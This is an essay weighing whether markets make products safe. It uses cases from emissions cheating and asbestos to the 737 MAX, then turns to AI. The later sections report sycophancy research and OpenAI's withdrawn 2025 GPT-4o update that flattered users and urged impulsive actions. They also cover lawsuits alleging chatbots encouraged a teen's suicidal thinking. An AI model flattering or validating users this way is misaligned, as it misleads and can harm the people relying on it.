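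These mechanics feared losing their employment if they refused to cheat on their customers' behalf, whereas Smith's workman feared losing his if he cheated his customers. Competition gave drivers what they wanted but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a statistical study that found carmakers, too, cheated more on emissions where competition was fiercer. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

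Leaded gasoline shows how long a product can keep selling when its harm falls mostly on people other than the buyer. Fuel companies began adding lead in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. A driver who bought leaded gasoline got a smoother engine, while the lead from his exhaust spread over everyone in the neighborhood. If he had given it up, his engine would have run worse and his own children would have had hardly any less lead in their blood. Lead began to disappear from American gasoline in the 1970s. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet federal exhaust limits, and regulators ordered cuts in the lead itself. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle et al., 1994) reports that the average level in people's blood fell by 78% between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, and attributes the fall mainly to the removal of lead from gasoline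 and from the solder in food cans.

### Harm that takes decades to appear

Smokers bear most of the harm of smoking, but it usually takes decades to appear. After researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, many smokers looked for a safer brand, and tobacco companies competed for their business. In 1952 Lorillard launched Kent cigarettes with a "Micronite" filter that it advertised as protecting health. Until 1956 the filter contained crocidolite, one of the most dangerous forms of asbestos. Customers were willing to pay for safety but could not tell whether they were getting it, so companies had a reason to make cigarettes seem safer, whether or not they were. Later, "light" cigarettes gave low tar readings on laboratory smoking machines, but smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply.

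Asbestos harmed people who had not bought it, and the harm was delayed. Builders and shipyards bought the insulation to protect against fire, and the workers who installed it breathed the dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, commonly appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. By then the managers who had decided to keep selling asbestos had taken their salaries and retired.

Lawsuits eventually forced asbestos companies to pay compensation. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the number of claims against it. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) reports that more than 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, at a cost of $70 billion to the companies and their insurers. Claimants kept about 42% of the money after legal and other expenses. The lawsuits helped end the use of asbestos in many products, but most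 of the exposure behind the claims had already happened.

### Expert buyers and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines are among the best-informed buyers in any industry, so customer ignorance cannot explain the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320 in 2010, and Boeing decided the next year to put new engines on the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down on its own. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. This happened in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

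Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, and pilots' manuals did not describe it. The FAA might have caught the fault, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed competitive pressure, Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

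Boeing eventually incurred more than $20 billion in costs and a long grounding of the fleet. Its share price was of little use as a warning, however. The shares dropped after the Indonesian crash but then recovered, closing at a record high on March 1, 2019, nine days before the second crash. When Boeing settled a criminal charge with the Justice Department in 2021, it agreed to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of those who died, who could also sue separately.

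### Who made the roads safer?

The US road death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over roughly that period. Simons and colleagues show that some of the technologies covered by those standards would have reached the road anyway.

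Safer vehicles explain only part of the fall in road deaths. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 exposed its occupants to 56% less risk of death than the average vehicle in the late 1950s. The occupant fatality rate fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*. If both figures use the same measure of exposure, better vehicles alone would have left 44% of the old risk, but only 19% remained. Other changes must then have cut the remaining risk by 57%, about the same proportion as better vehicles did. Safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care are obvious candidates.

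Combining these figures with the 63% that Simons and colleagues attribute to regulation gives a very rough breakdown of the whole decline. About 30% would be due to federal vehicle standards, a little under 20% to features that carmakers added voluntarily, and the remaining half to changes outside the vehicle's design. These estimates are good only for orders of magnitude, because the calculation mixes different periods and treats a share of monetary benefits as a share of lives saved.

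This division does not count lawsuits and public research separately, because their effects show up in the design of cars. In 1968 a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a manufacturer must design cars with foreseeable collisions in mind. The federal standards took effect the same year, so the trend in deaths doesn't show how much each contributed. A feature that a carmaker added because it feared jury verdicts would count as voluntary. So would one that it copied from public research, such as the stronger door latches of the mid-1950s, which followed Cornell University's findings on how often people died after being thrown from cars. NHTSA's own research made later improvements measurable. Kahane explains in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that the agency began evaluating safety technologies in 1975 and had covered virtually all the life-saving ones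 by 2014.

A safety device may achieve little if its owner doesn't value it. Federal rules put seat belts in new cars by 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore them. New York passed the first state law requiring their use in 1984, according to ABC 17 News, and by 2012 belt use had reached 86%.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that estimates of lives saved left out changes in how people drive. He thought people who feel better protected drive faster or less carefully. He fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 to 1965, projected it into the years after regulation, and compared the projection with actual death rates. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no reduction. In his national figures, the standards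 saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

His objection applies to NHTSA's method, which uses records of deaths and cannot easily identify crashes that happened only because someone felt safe. He was also right that roads were becoming safer long before 1968, by which time the death rate per mile had fallen about 70% from its 1925 level. But his conclusion that the offset was complete has not held up well. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compared states that adopted belt laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to other people.

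### Medicines, and what regulation costs

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The harm was quick and easy to trace, and no sensible company would have knowingly sold the product. Market discipline couldn't prevent the deaths because Massengill didn't foresee the danger. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

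A second law followed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the existing rules. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked. Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, to about 16. He found little evidence that these drugs were better than earlier ones, and concluded that doctors and patients had already been quick to abandon useless drugs. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all the drugs they bought.

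Some patients die waiting for a good drug because of the delay, but no agency gets the blame for their deaths. Peltzman's estimate is probably too high, because new drugs also became scarcer in Britain during the 1960s, though less sharply. His faith in doctors' judgment also looks doubtful. When the FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many had been on sale for years. Patients who recover after taking an ineffective drug can't tell that they would have recovered without it.

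Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, posed the same difficulty. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people whether or not they take it, so neither a patient who had one nor her doctor could tell whether the drug had caused it. Only large trials could reveal the excess. When one of Merck's own trials did so, the company withdrew the drug and its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. That penalty depended on a study that most patients could never have carried out or commissioned.

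### When the harm comes back to the seller

The cases differ in so many ways that no single comparison settles what makes market discipline work. Comparisons within an industry are more convincing because the kinds of firms and buyers stay roughly the same. The same carmakers that competed to protect drivers in crash tests also competed, according to Kellogg Insight, by cheating on exhaust emissions. Crash protection benefited the buyer, while strangers bore most of the damage from pollution. Los Angeles diners already cared about dirty kitchens before January 1998, when they began to see which restaurants had them.

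Markets therefore do best at making products safe when harm reaches the buyer soon and the buyer can see it and trace it to the seller. Few dangers meet all these conditions on their own, so someone usually had to make the danger visible, such as county inspectors, insurers running crash tests or researchers running a drug trial. Better information about the product was of limited use where the victims were not the customers, since New York drivers already knew which garages would pass their cars.

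## Does rising welfare show that markets produce safety?

Life expectancy more than doubled in the same century in which companies sold asbestos and leaded gasoline. A defender of markets can therefore accept every failure in the record of cars, fuel and medicines and still argue that the gains may have outweighed the harm, and that the same may prove true of AI. That argument depends on how much of the improvement markets caused, and on whether we can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe from a record of improvement.

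### How much life has improved

At the death rates of 1900, a newborn could expect to live 32 years. By 2023, life expectancy had risen to 73 years and had more than doubled in every region, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Adults gained years too, so falling child mortality explains only part of the rise. World Health Organization (WHO) estimates show that life expectancy had nearly recovered from the covid pandemic by 2023, at 73.3 years compared with 73.4 in 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health has recovered more slowly, to 62.8.

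Around 1800, more than a third of children died before age five, according to Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018), though estimates for that period are very uncertain. Today fewer than four in a hundred do. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) counts 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024 and finds that the death rate has fallen by 60% since 1990. But the decline slowed from 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% a year since then.

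The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that the share of people this poor fell from about 60% in 1950 to about 10% now. The number fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for 2026, a small difference given how hard poverty is to measure.

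Progress against poverty has stalled as well. The share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019. If the pace of 2000–13 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). A broader UN index, which includes problems such as lack of sanitation and schooling, rose this year for the first time since its creation in 2010. It now counts 1.2 billion people as poor, according to The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). Population growth explains much of the increase, and only 13 of the 108 countries had new data.

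### Growth, germs and waterworks

The case for crediting markets is strongest for poverty. The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty since 1990 largely to economic growth in East and South Asia, but says growth is not enough without infrastructure, education and working institutions. Mahler links the recent stall to war, corruption and bad economic management, all of which also keep markets from working. The figures from before about 1980 can't independently show that growth reduced poverty. Few countries had household surveys then, so Mahler estimates poverty from national economic growth, using strong assumptions about how much of it reached the poor.

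Longer lives are harder to attribute to markets. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy with national income across countries in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in each period, but life expectancy at a given income also rose over time, so people in a poor country in the 1960s lived longer than people in an equally poor country had in the 1930s. Preston attributed only 10% to 25% of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to growth in countries' own incomes. The rest came from advances that a country could adopt without first getting richer, such as vaccines and mosquito control.

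The Princeton economist Angus Deaton reached a similar view in *Global Patterns of Income and Health* (2006). He pointed out that infant mortality in China fell fastest before economic growth accelerated around 1980, and fell more slowly once incomes began to rise rapidly.

Preston's calculation probably gives markets too little credit. It counts only a country's own income, although rich economies paid for much of the research that poor countries later used. DDT, for example, came from a Swiss chemical company's laboratory, while governments organized the spraying that cut malaria. Growth also saves lives. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that developing countries' poor economic performance in the 1980s caused more than half a million additional child deaths in 1990 alone.

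Economists have tried to measure how much one cause, clean water, reduced deaths. American cities began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times in the early 20th century, so researchers can check whether deaths fell when treatment began. David Cutler and Grant Miller did this for 13 cities in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005). They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in the cities' death rates between 1900 and 1936 and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

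D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees challenged this result in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They found errors in the earlier data, extended the study to 25 cities and the years up to 1940, and added sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. They concluded that none of the measures they studied contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. Their larger sample makes the original estimate hard to defend at its full size. But a smaller effect from waterworks does not show that markets caused the rest of the decline. Better food, less crowded housing and smaller families may have contributed, and rising incomes explain only some of those changes.

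WHO official Alain Labrique, quoted in Global Issues, calls longer life "one of the great achievements of public health." The recent decline in child deaths supports him, though one would expect a public-health agency to make this claim. According to UNICEF, death rates among children aged one month to five years have fallen since 2000 by 75% for diarrhea and 63% for pneumonia. The WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) says proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could prevent most of the remaining deaths. Parents without money cannot create much demand for such measures, however much they value their children's lives.

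### A dispute over capitalism and poverty

In *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty* (2023), Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel reject even the claim that capitalism lifted people out of poverty. They examined laborers' wages relative to the cost of subsistence, people's heights, and death rates in five world regions since the 16th century. They concluded that extreme poverty was not the normal condition of humanity before capitalism. They found that wages and heights fell where capitalism arrived, and people died younger. Lasting improvement came centuries later, around the time that labor movements, socialist parties and anti-colonial struggles gained strength.

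*Capitalist Reforms and Extreme Poverty in China* (2023), co-written by Michail Moatsos, measures poverty by whether people could afford a basic basket of food and other necessities at local prices. On this measure, an average of only 5.6% of Chinese people were extremely poor between 1981 and 1990, but the rate rose as high as 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s, when necessities became much more expensive. The World Bank's figures show poverty falling steeply over the same period.

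In an earlier version of his argument, Hickel suggested that historical statistics wrongly count a move into paid work as an escape from poverty, because they leave out the food that peasants grew and the land that they shared. Joe Hasell and Max Roser replied in *How Do We Know the History of Extreme Poverty?* (2019) that the estimates are meant to include what families produced for themselves. The later papers also have weaknesses. Laborers' wages are weak evidence of how peasants who worked their own land lived. The Chinese result depends heavily on official prices, which make people look better off than they were if the shops had little to sell at those prices.

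The two sides also disagree about what capitalism is. Sullivan and Hickel include slavery and colonial conquest, which drove up death rates in the Americas and Africa. Their opponents usually mean voluntary exchange under the protection of law, which slavery violates. Wage data cannot settle that disagreement. Even if capitalism lifted people out of poverty, as the usual story says, that would not show that profit makes sellers careful. It would show that market growth made poor people richer. This is how the Wildavskys say markets make people safer, and it works even if many individual products are dangerous.

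### Planned economies

Central planning is the obvious alternative to compare with markets. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and Our World in Data lists it among the largest drops in life expectancy since the Second World War. Still, Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues report in *An Exploration of China's Mortality Decline under Mao* (2015) that life expectancy in China rose from between 35 and 40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, one of the fastest sustained increases on record. Soviet life expectancy stopped rising in the 1960s. But after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia freed its prices, male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

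The Soviet state could be careless with dangerous technology. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had also proposed the international campaign that eradicated smallpox and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, but it later produced smallpox as a weapon.

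At Chernobyl in 1986, operators shut down a reactor whose control rods could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Engineers had noticed the flaw at another plant in 1983, but the operators had received no clear warning. About 30 people died within months, and the WHO and other agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed.

These disasters are evidence against the view that removing the profit motive would make technology safe. A state without shareholders can still race its rivals, hide its mistakes and put output ahead of caution. This supports the claim that markets do better than one alternative, the Soviet system. But the Soviet Union lacked a free press, independent courts and competitive elections as well as markets, so the comparison cannot show which absence mattered most. The economist Amartya Sen has argued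 that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, which suggests that markets deserve only part of the credit. Federal regulators also required the strong containment buildings that American power reactors had and Chernobyl lacked.

### The 2% that innovators keep

Even if markets caused most of the improvement, a measure of their benefits does not necessarily show how safe they are. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in American business between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices. Andreessen cites the figure, rounded to 2%, in his manifesto.

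Nordhaus compared profits with the growth of productivity. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of what an innovation saves, and that this extra profit shrinks by around 20% a year as rivals copy the idea. A simplified version of the calculation shows how these numbers lead to his result. An innovation that saves a dollar every year is worth 1/r today at a discount rate of r. The innovator's profit from it is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20), so the innovator's share is

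0.07 · r / (r + 0.20)

This comes to about 2.2% if r is a little above 9%.

The estimate is a good reason to value innovation, but it does not measure danger. Productivity statistics record firms' inputs and outputs without subtracting injuries to people downwind, so they could count lead's benefit to engines as progress and leave out the harm to children's brains. Suppose a product is worth $100 to society apart from its side effects, its maker keeps $2 of that, and the product also does $150 of damage to strangers. The maker still profits as long as it has to pay for less than $2 of the damage.

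Nordhaus's result also implies that companies have reason to spend too little on safety research. A company that discovers a better way to prevent accidents will keep very little of the value if its competitors can copy the method.

### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the deaths in a given year, so it does not reflect dangers that have not yet struck. Suppose humanity faced a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone. In a population of about 8 billion, that would mean 8 million expected deaths a year, more than the number of children who now die before the age of five. These expected deaths would not appear in any welfare statistic before the catastrophe happened. Even when a disaster does happen, its effect on the statistics can soon disappear. Covid lowered world life expectancy to 71.5 years in 2021, according to The New Indian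 Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026), but it had almost recovered two years later.

About 250 years have passed since the start of the Industrial Revolution, and no catastrophe has ended civilization. If the yearly chance of ruin is p and stays constant, the chance of 250 clean years in a row is

(1 − p)^250

With p at 0.1%, this is 78%. Most societies that ran such a risk would therefore look back on a perfect record.

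Setting the formula equal to 5% gives p ≈ 1.2%, the highest yearly risk that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence. If the yearly risk had been higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1.2% would add up to about a 70% chance of ruin. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean years.

None of this suggests that the risk really was 1.2%. A clean record is about twelve times as likely if there was no risk as if the risk was 1% a year, so it is decent evidence against a risk of that size. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely if there was no risk as if the risk was 0.1% a year, so someone who thought those two equally likely beforehand should hardly change her mind.

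A defender might answer that a risk of 0.1% a year would have been worth taking. By a rough calculation, adding that risk to today's death rates would shorten a newborn's life expectancy by nearly 3 years, while life expectancy has risen by 41 years since 1900. This is a serious reply for people alive today, but it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. It also assumes that the risk is known. At 1.2% a year, the loss would be around 25 years, and the defender cannot tell from the record alone which figure is right.

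The assumption of constant risk also favors the defender, because steam engines and power looms could not have destroyed civilization. If the count starts with the first nuclear weapons, it covers only about 80 years without such a catastrophe, too few to rule out an annual risk below 3.7%. A simple count also ignores near misses. It includes 1962 as a safe year, although President Kennedy privately put the odds of war during that year's Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even," according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

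### Feared technologies that turned out safe

Optimists often cite past fears that look foolish now. In a 2023 debate on AI risk, LeCun mentioned Socrates' objections to writing, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. By this reasoning, people will learn to stop fearing AI too.

A list of fears that now seem silly suffers from survivorship bias, because it includes only technologies that turned out well. It leaves out leaded gasoline, which the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned in 1925 would poison the public. People who feared hydrogen airships were right too. A fair test would collect warnings made before anyone knew the outcome and count how many came true. It would also have to separate technologies that were safe all along from those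 that became safe because somebody heeded the warning. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, have done less harm than scientists feared mainly because governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out.

For disasters that leave no survivors, the selection is more extreme. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, so the frequency of such events in the historical record may be misleadingly low. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens over some period and Q the chance that it leaves nobody alive. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

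(1 − Q)P / (1 − PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance (P) of striking each of 100 planets, and a 90% chance (Q) of killing everyone on a planet it strikes, we would expect it to strike 50 planets and leave survivors on 5 of them. Historians would then exist on 55 planets, only 5 of which (9%) have had a catastrophe. Historians who took 9% as the true chance of a catastrophe would greatly underestimate the risk.

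The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not make ordinary inference misleading. People are more likely to survive where the risk is low, so their survival is itself evidence of low risk, and a historian who counts it as evidence need not correct for anything further. If Thomas is right, the calculation from 250 clean years stands, and it still does not rule out a yearly risk of 1.2%.

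A very long record can be much more reassuring. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to argue that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 14,000 a year. The bound covers dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, which threatened people throughout that time, but not dangers that people have only recently learned to create.

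Optimists can also replace the hand-picked list with the whole history of invention. Suppose people have introduced 1,000 major technologies and none has ended civilization. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance that a typical new technology does so is probably below 0.3%. This is good reason to doubt any warning that rests only on a technology being new. But its strength depends on AI being typical of the group, and most of the group, from bronze casting to the sewing machine, could not have ended civilization however badly people used it. Perhaps three technologies so far, including nuclear weapons and engineered germs, have had anything like that power. With only three cases, the same arithmetic rules out only a chance above 63% that such a technology ends civilization.

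## Which AI failures do customers punish, and which do they reward?

Hardly any AI failures so far have come close to catastrophe. Most are bad answers, and customers are usually the ones who get them. Market discipline worked best for restaurants and cars when the harm fell on customers who could see it, so the argument that competition makes products safe is most likely to hold for everyday AI products.

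### Models that follow instructions

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI began selling in 2020, had learned to continue whatever text it received. A customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a child might get back a list of similar requests. OpenAI trained it further on people's example answers and ratings, and in 2022 made the result, InstructGPT, the default for customers building on its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. InstructGPT also invented material about half as often when the answer had to come from a supplied text.

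Alignment researchers had helped develop this kind of training, and it made the product more useful, so safety work and commercial interest can coincide. But customers were paying for a model that followed instructions, which is only sometimes safe. When the researchers asked InstructGPT and GPT-3 for something toxic, InstructGPT's output was more toxic.

Businesses have good reason to care about AI errors. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, about half of the respondents whose organizations used AI reported at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third of all respondents reported trouble with inaccurate output. It's less clear that businesses punish suppliers for these errors. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their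 existing supplier. Menlo concluded that buyers choose on performance more than price. That fits the claim that customers reward reliability, but "performance" includes capability as well as reliability, and a survey like this can't separate the two.

### Who pays for a safer chatbot?

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyze accidents of roughly this size. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers each firm's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about a cancellation, for which the firm loses reputation or pays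 a penalty.

Both sides can make accidents rarer by collecting examples of good and bad behavior and training on them. If the provider collects n examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's cost of serving one customer is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, and b measures how much accidents cost the firm when safety data are scarce. The number β sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because a provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

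The provider first chooses n. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, chooses its own k, and decides how much to sell. The provider pays nothing when a firm's chatbot causes an accident, but it still has a reason to invest because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

Let λ be the price of one example to a firm, and let A be the profit the firm loses for each extra dollar in its cost per customer. The firm picks k to make the following sum as small as possible:

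A · b / (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

Setting the rate of change to zero gives the total amount of safety data it wants:

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider's share already exceeds this amount, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it tops up the difference.

Competition enters through A. A firm with lower costs wins customers from its rivals and counts their business as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained much less. Tsoy's formulas imply that A is larger than the industry's own figure by the factor

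(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1, each firm then wants about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit. Rivalry pushes firms to spend more on safety than a cartel would choose.

Adding competitors does not necessarily make chatbots safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five cuts the amount of safety data each firm wants by about a fifth, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per customer. With enough firms, the provider may do all the safety training itself, since every example it collects helps all of them. In that case, adding more firms does increase safety.

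The provider invests too little because it bargains for only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half of each firm's gain through a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. While the firms are still adding their own data, the provider will collect only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall at greater expense, so their chatbots are no less safe. If the firms have left all the safety work to the provider, its weaker incentive makes the chatbots less safe. The provider invests even less if it charges by the token, the fragment of text by which AI companies often measure use.

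This account of how profit can pay for safety is coherent, but Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The formula describes small errors that grow in number with use and fall smoothly as training data accumulate. There would be no such data for a disaster that had never happened before. Tsoy also finds that firms sometimes invest more than is best for "market welfare", but that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and the best level of investment can then rise or fall, because safer chatbots are also cheaper to run and firms use them more.

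The model also assumes that accidents cost the firm money. If customers notice only one accident in a hundred and nobody else penalizes the firm for the rest, b falls to a hundredth of its former value. With β at 1, firms want a tenth as much safety data, and accidents become ten times as common. If customers enjoy the behavior that safety training would remove, b is negative and no firm would pay to remove that behavior.

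### The appeal of flattery

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and how it affects people. They put requests for personal advice to 11 widely used models and counted how often the reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

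The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

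The people whose judgment suffered liked the product better. In the live conversations, they rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They often called it "objective" or "fair". An earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that participants made such remarks about equally often whichever chatbot they had used. So users apparently could not tell a flattering chatbot from an honest one, which makes candor a credence quality.

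Knowing the source did not help much either. In another experiment in the 2026 paper, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply thought less of its advice than those who believed that a person had, but it swayed them just as much.

The experiments probably overstate how strongly people prefer flattery to sensible advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral adviser for comparison. In the live study, they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Many people would rather not go back to someone who condemned them, especially unfairly, and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also asked people after only one session what they would do, and nobody had to pay or come back. The finding that approval wins higher ratings is solid, but it doesn't show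 that honest chatbots lose customers in the long run.

Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers train models on users' immediate satisfaction. An episode at OpenAI the year before their paper appeared partly supports this view.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Users complained loudly, and three days after the release the company began restoring an earlier version.

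Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing how they responded. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company decided to launch because the A/B test results were good. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that users in the test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

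OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. These ratings measured what customers wanted from one answer at a time, and OpenAI supplied more of it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same customers then forced the company to withdraw the update within days, so a defender of markets can fairly call the episode a success. Leaded gasoline, by comparison, stayed on sale for decades. But this flattery was unusually easy to notice. People posted absurd examples online, and others could try the same questions themselves. A version that was only slightly too agreeable would have given them little to post and might have scored just as well in the tests.

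Customers also objected when OpenAI removed some of the warmth. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. So many users protested that OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Some protesters missed its style or had built their work around it, so the protest was not simply a demand for flattery. It also came from a minority. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though people on the free plan could not choose it.

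### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Cheng and colleagues used fairly minor conflicts in their live experiment to avoid distressing participants. Several families have accused chatbot companies of contributing to much worse harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions or breakdowns.

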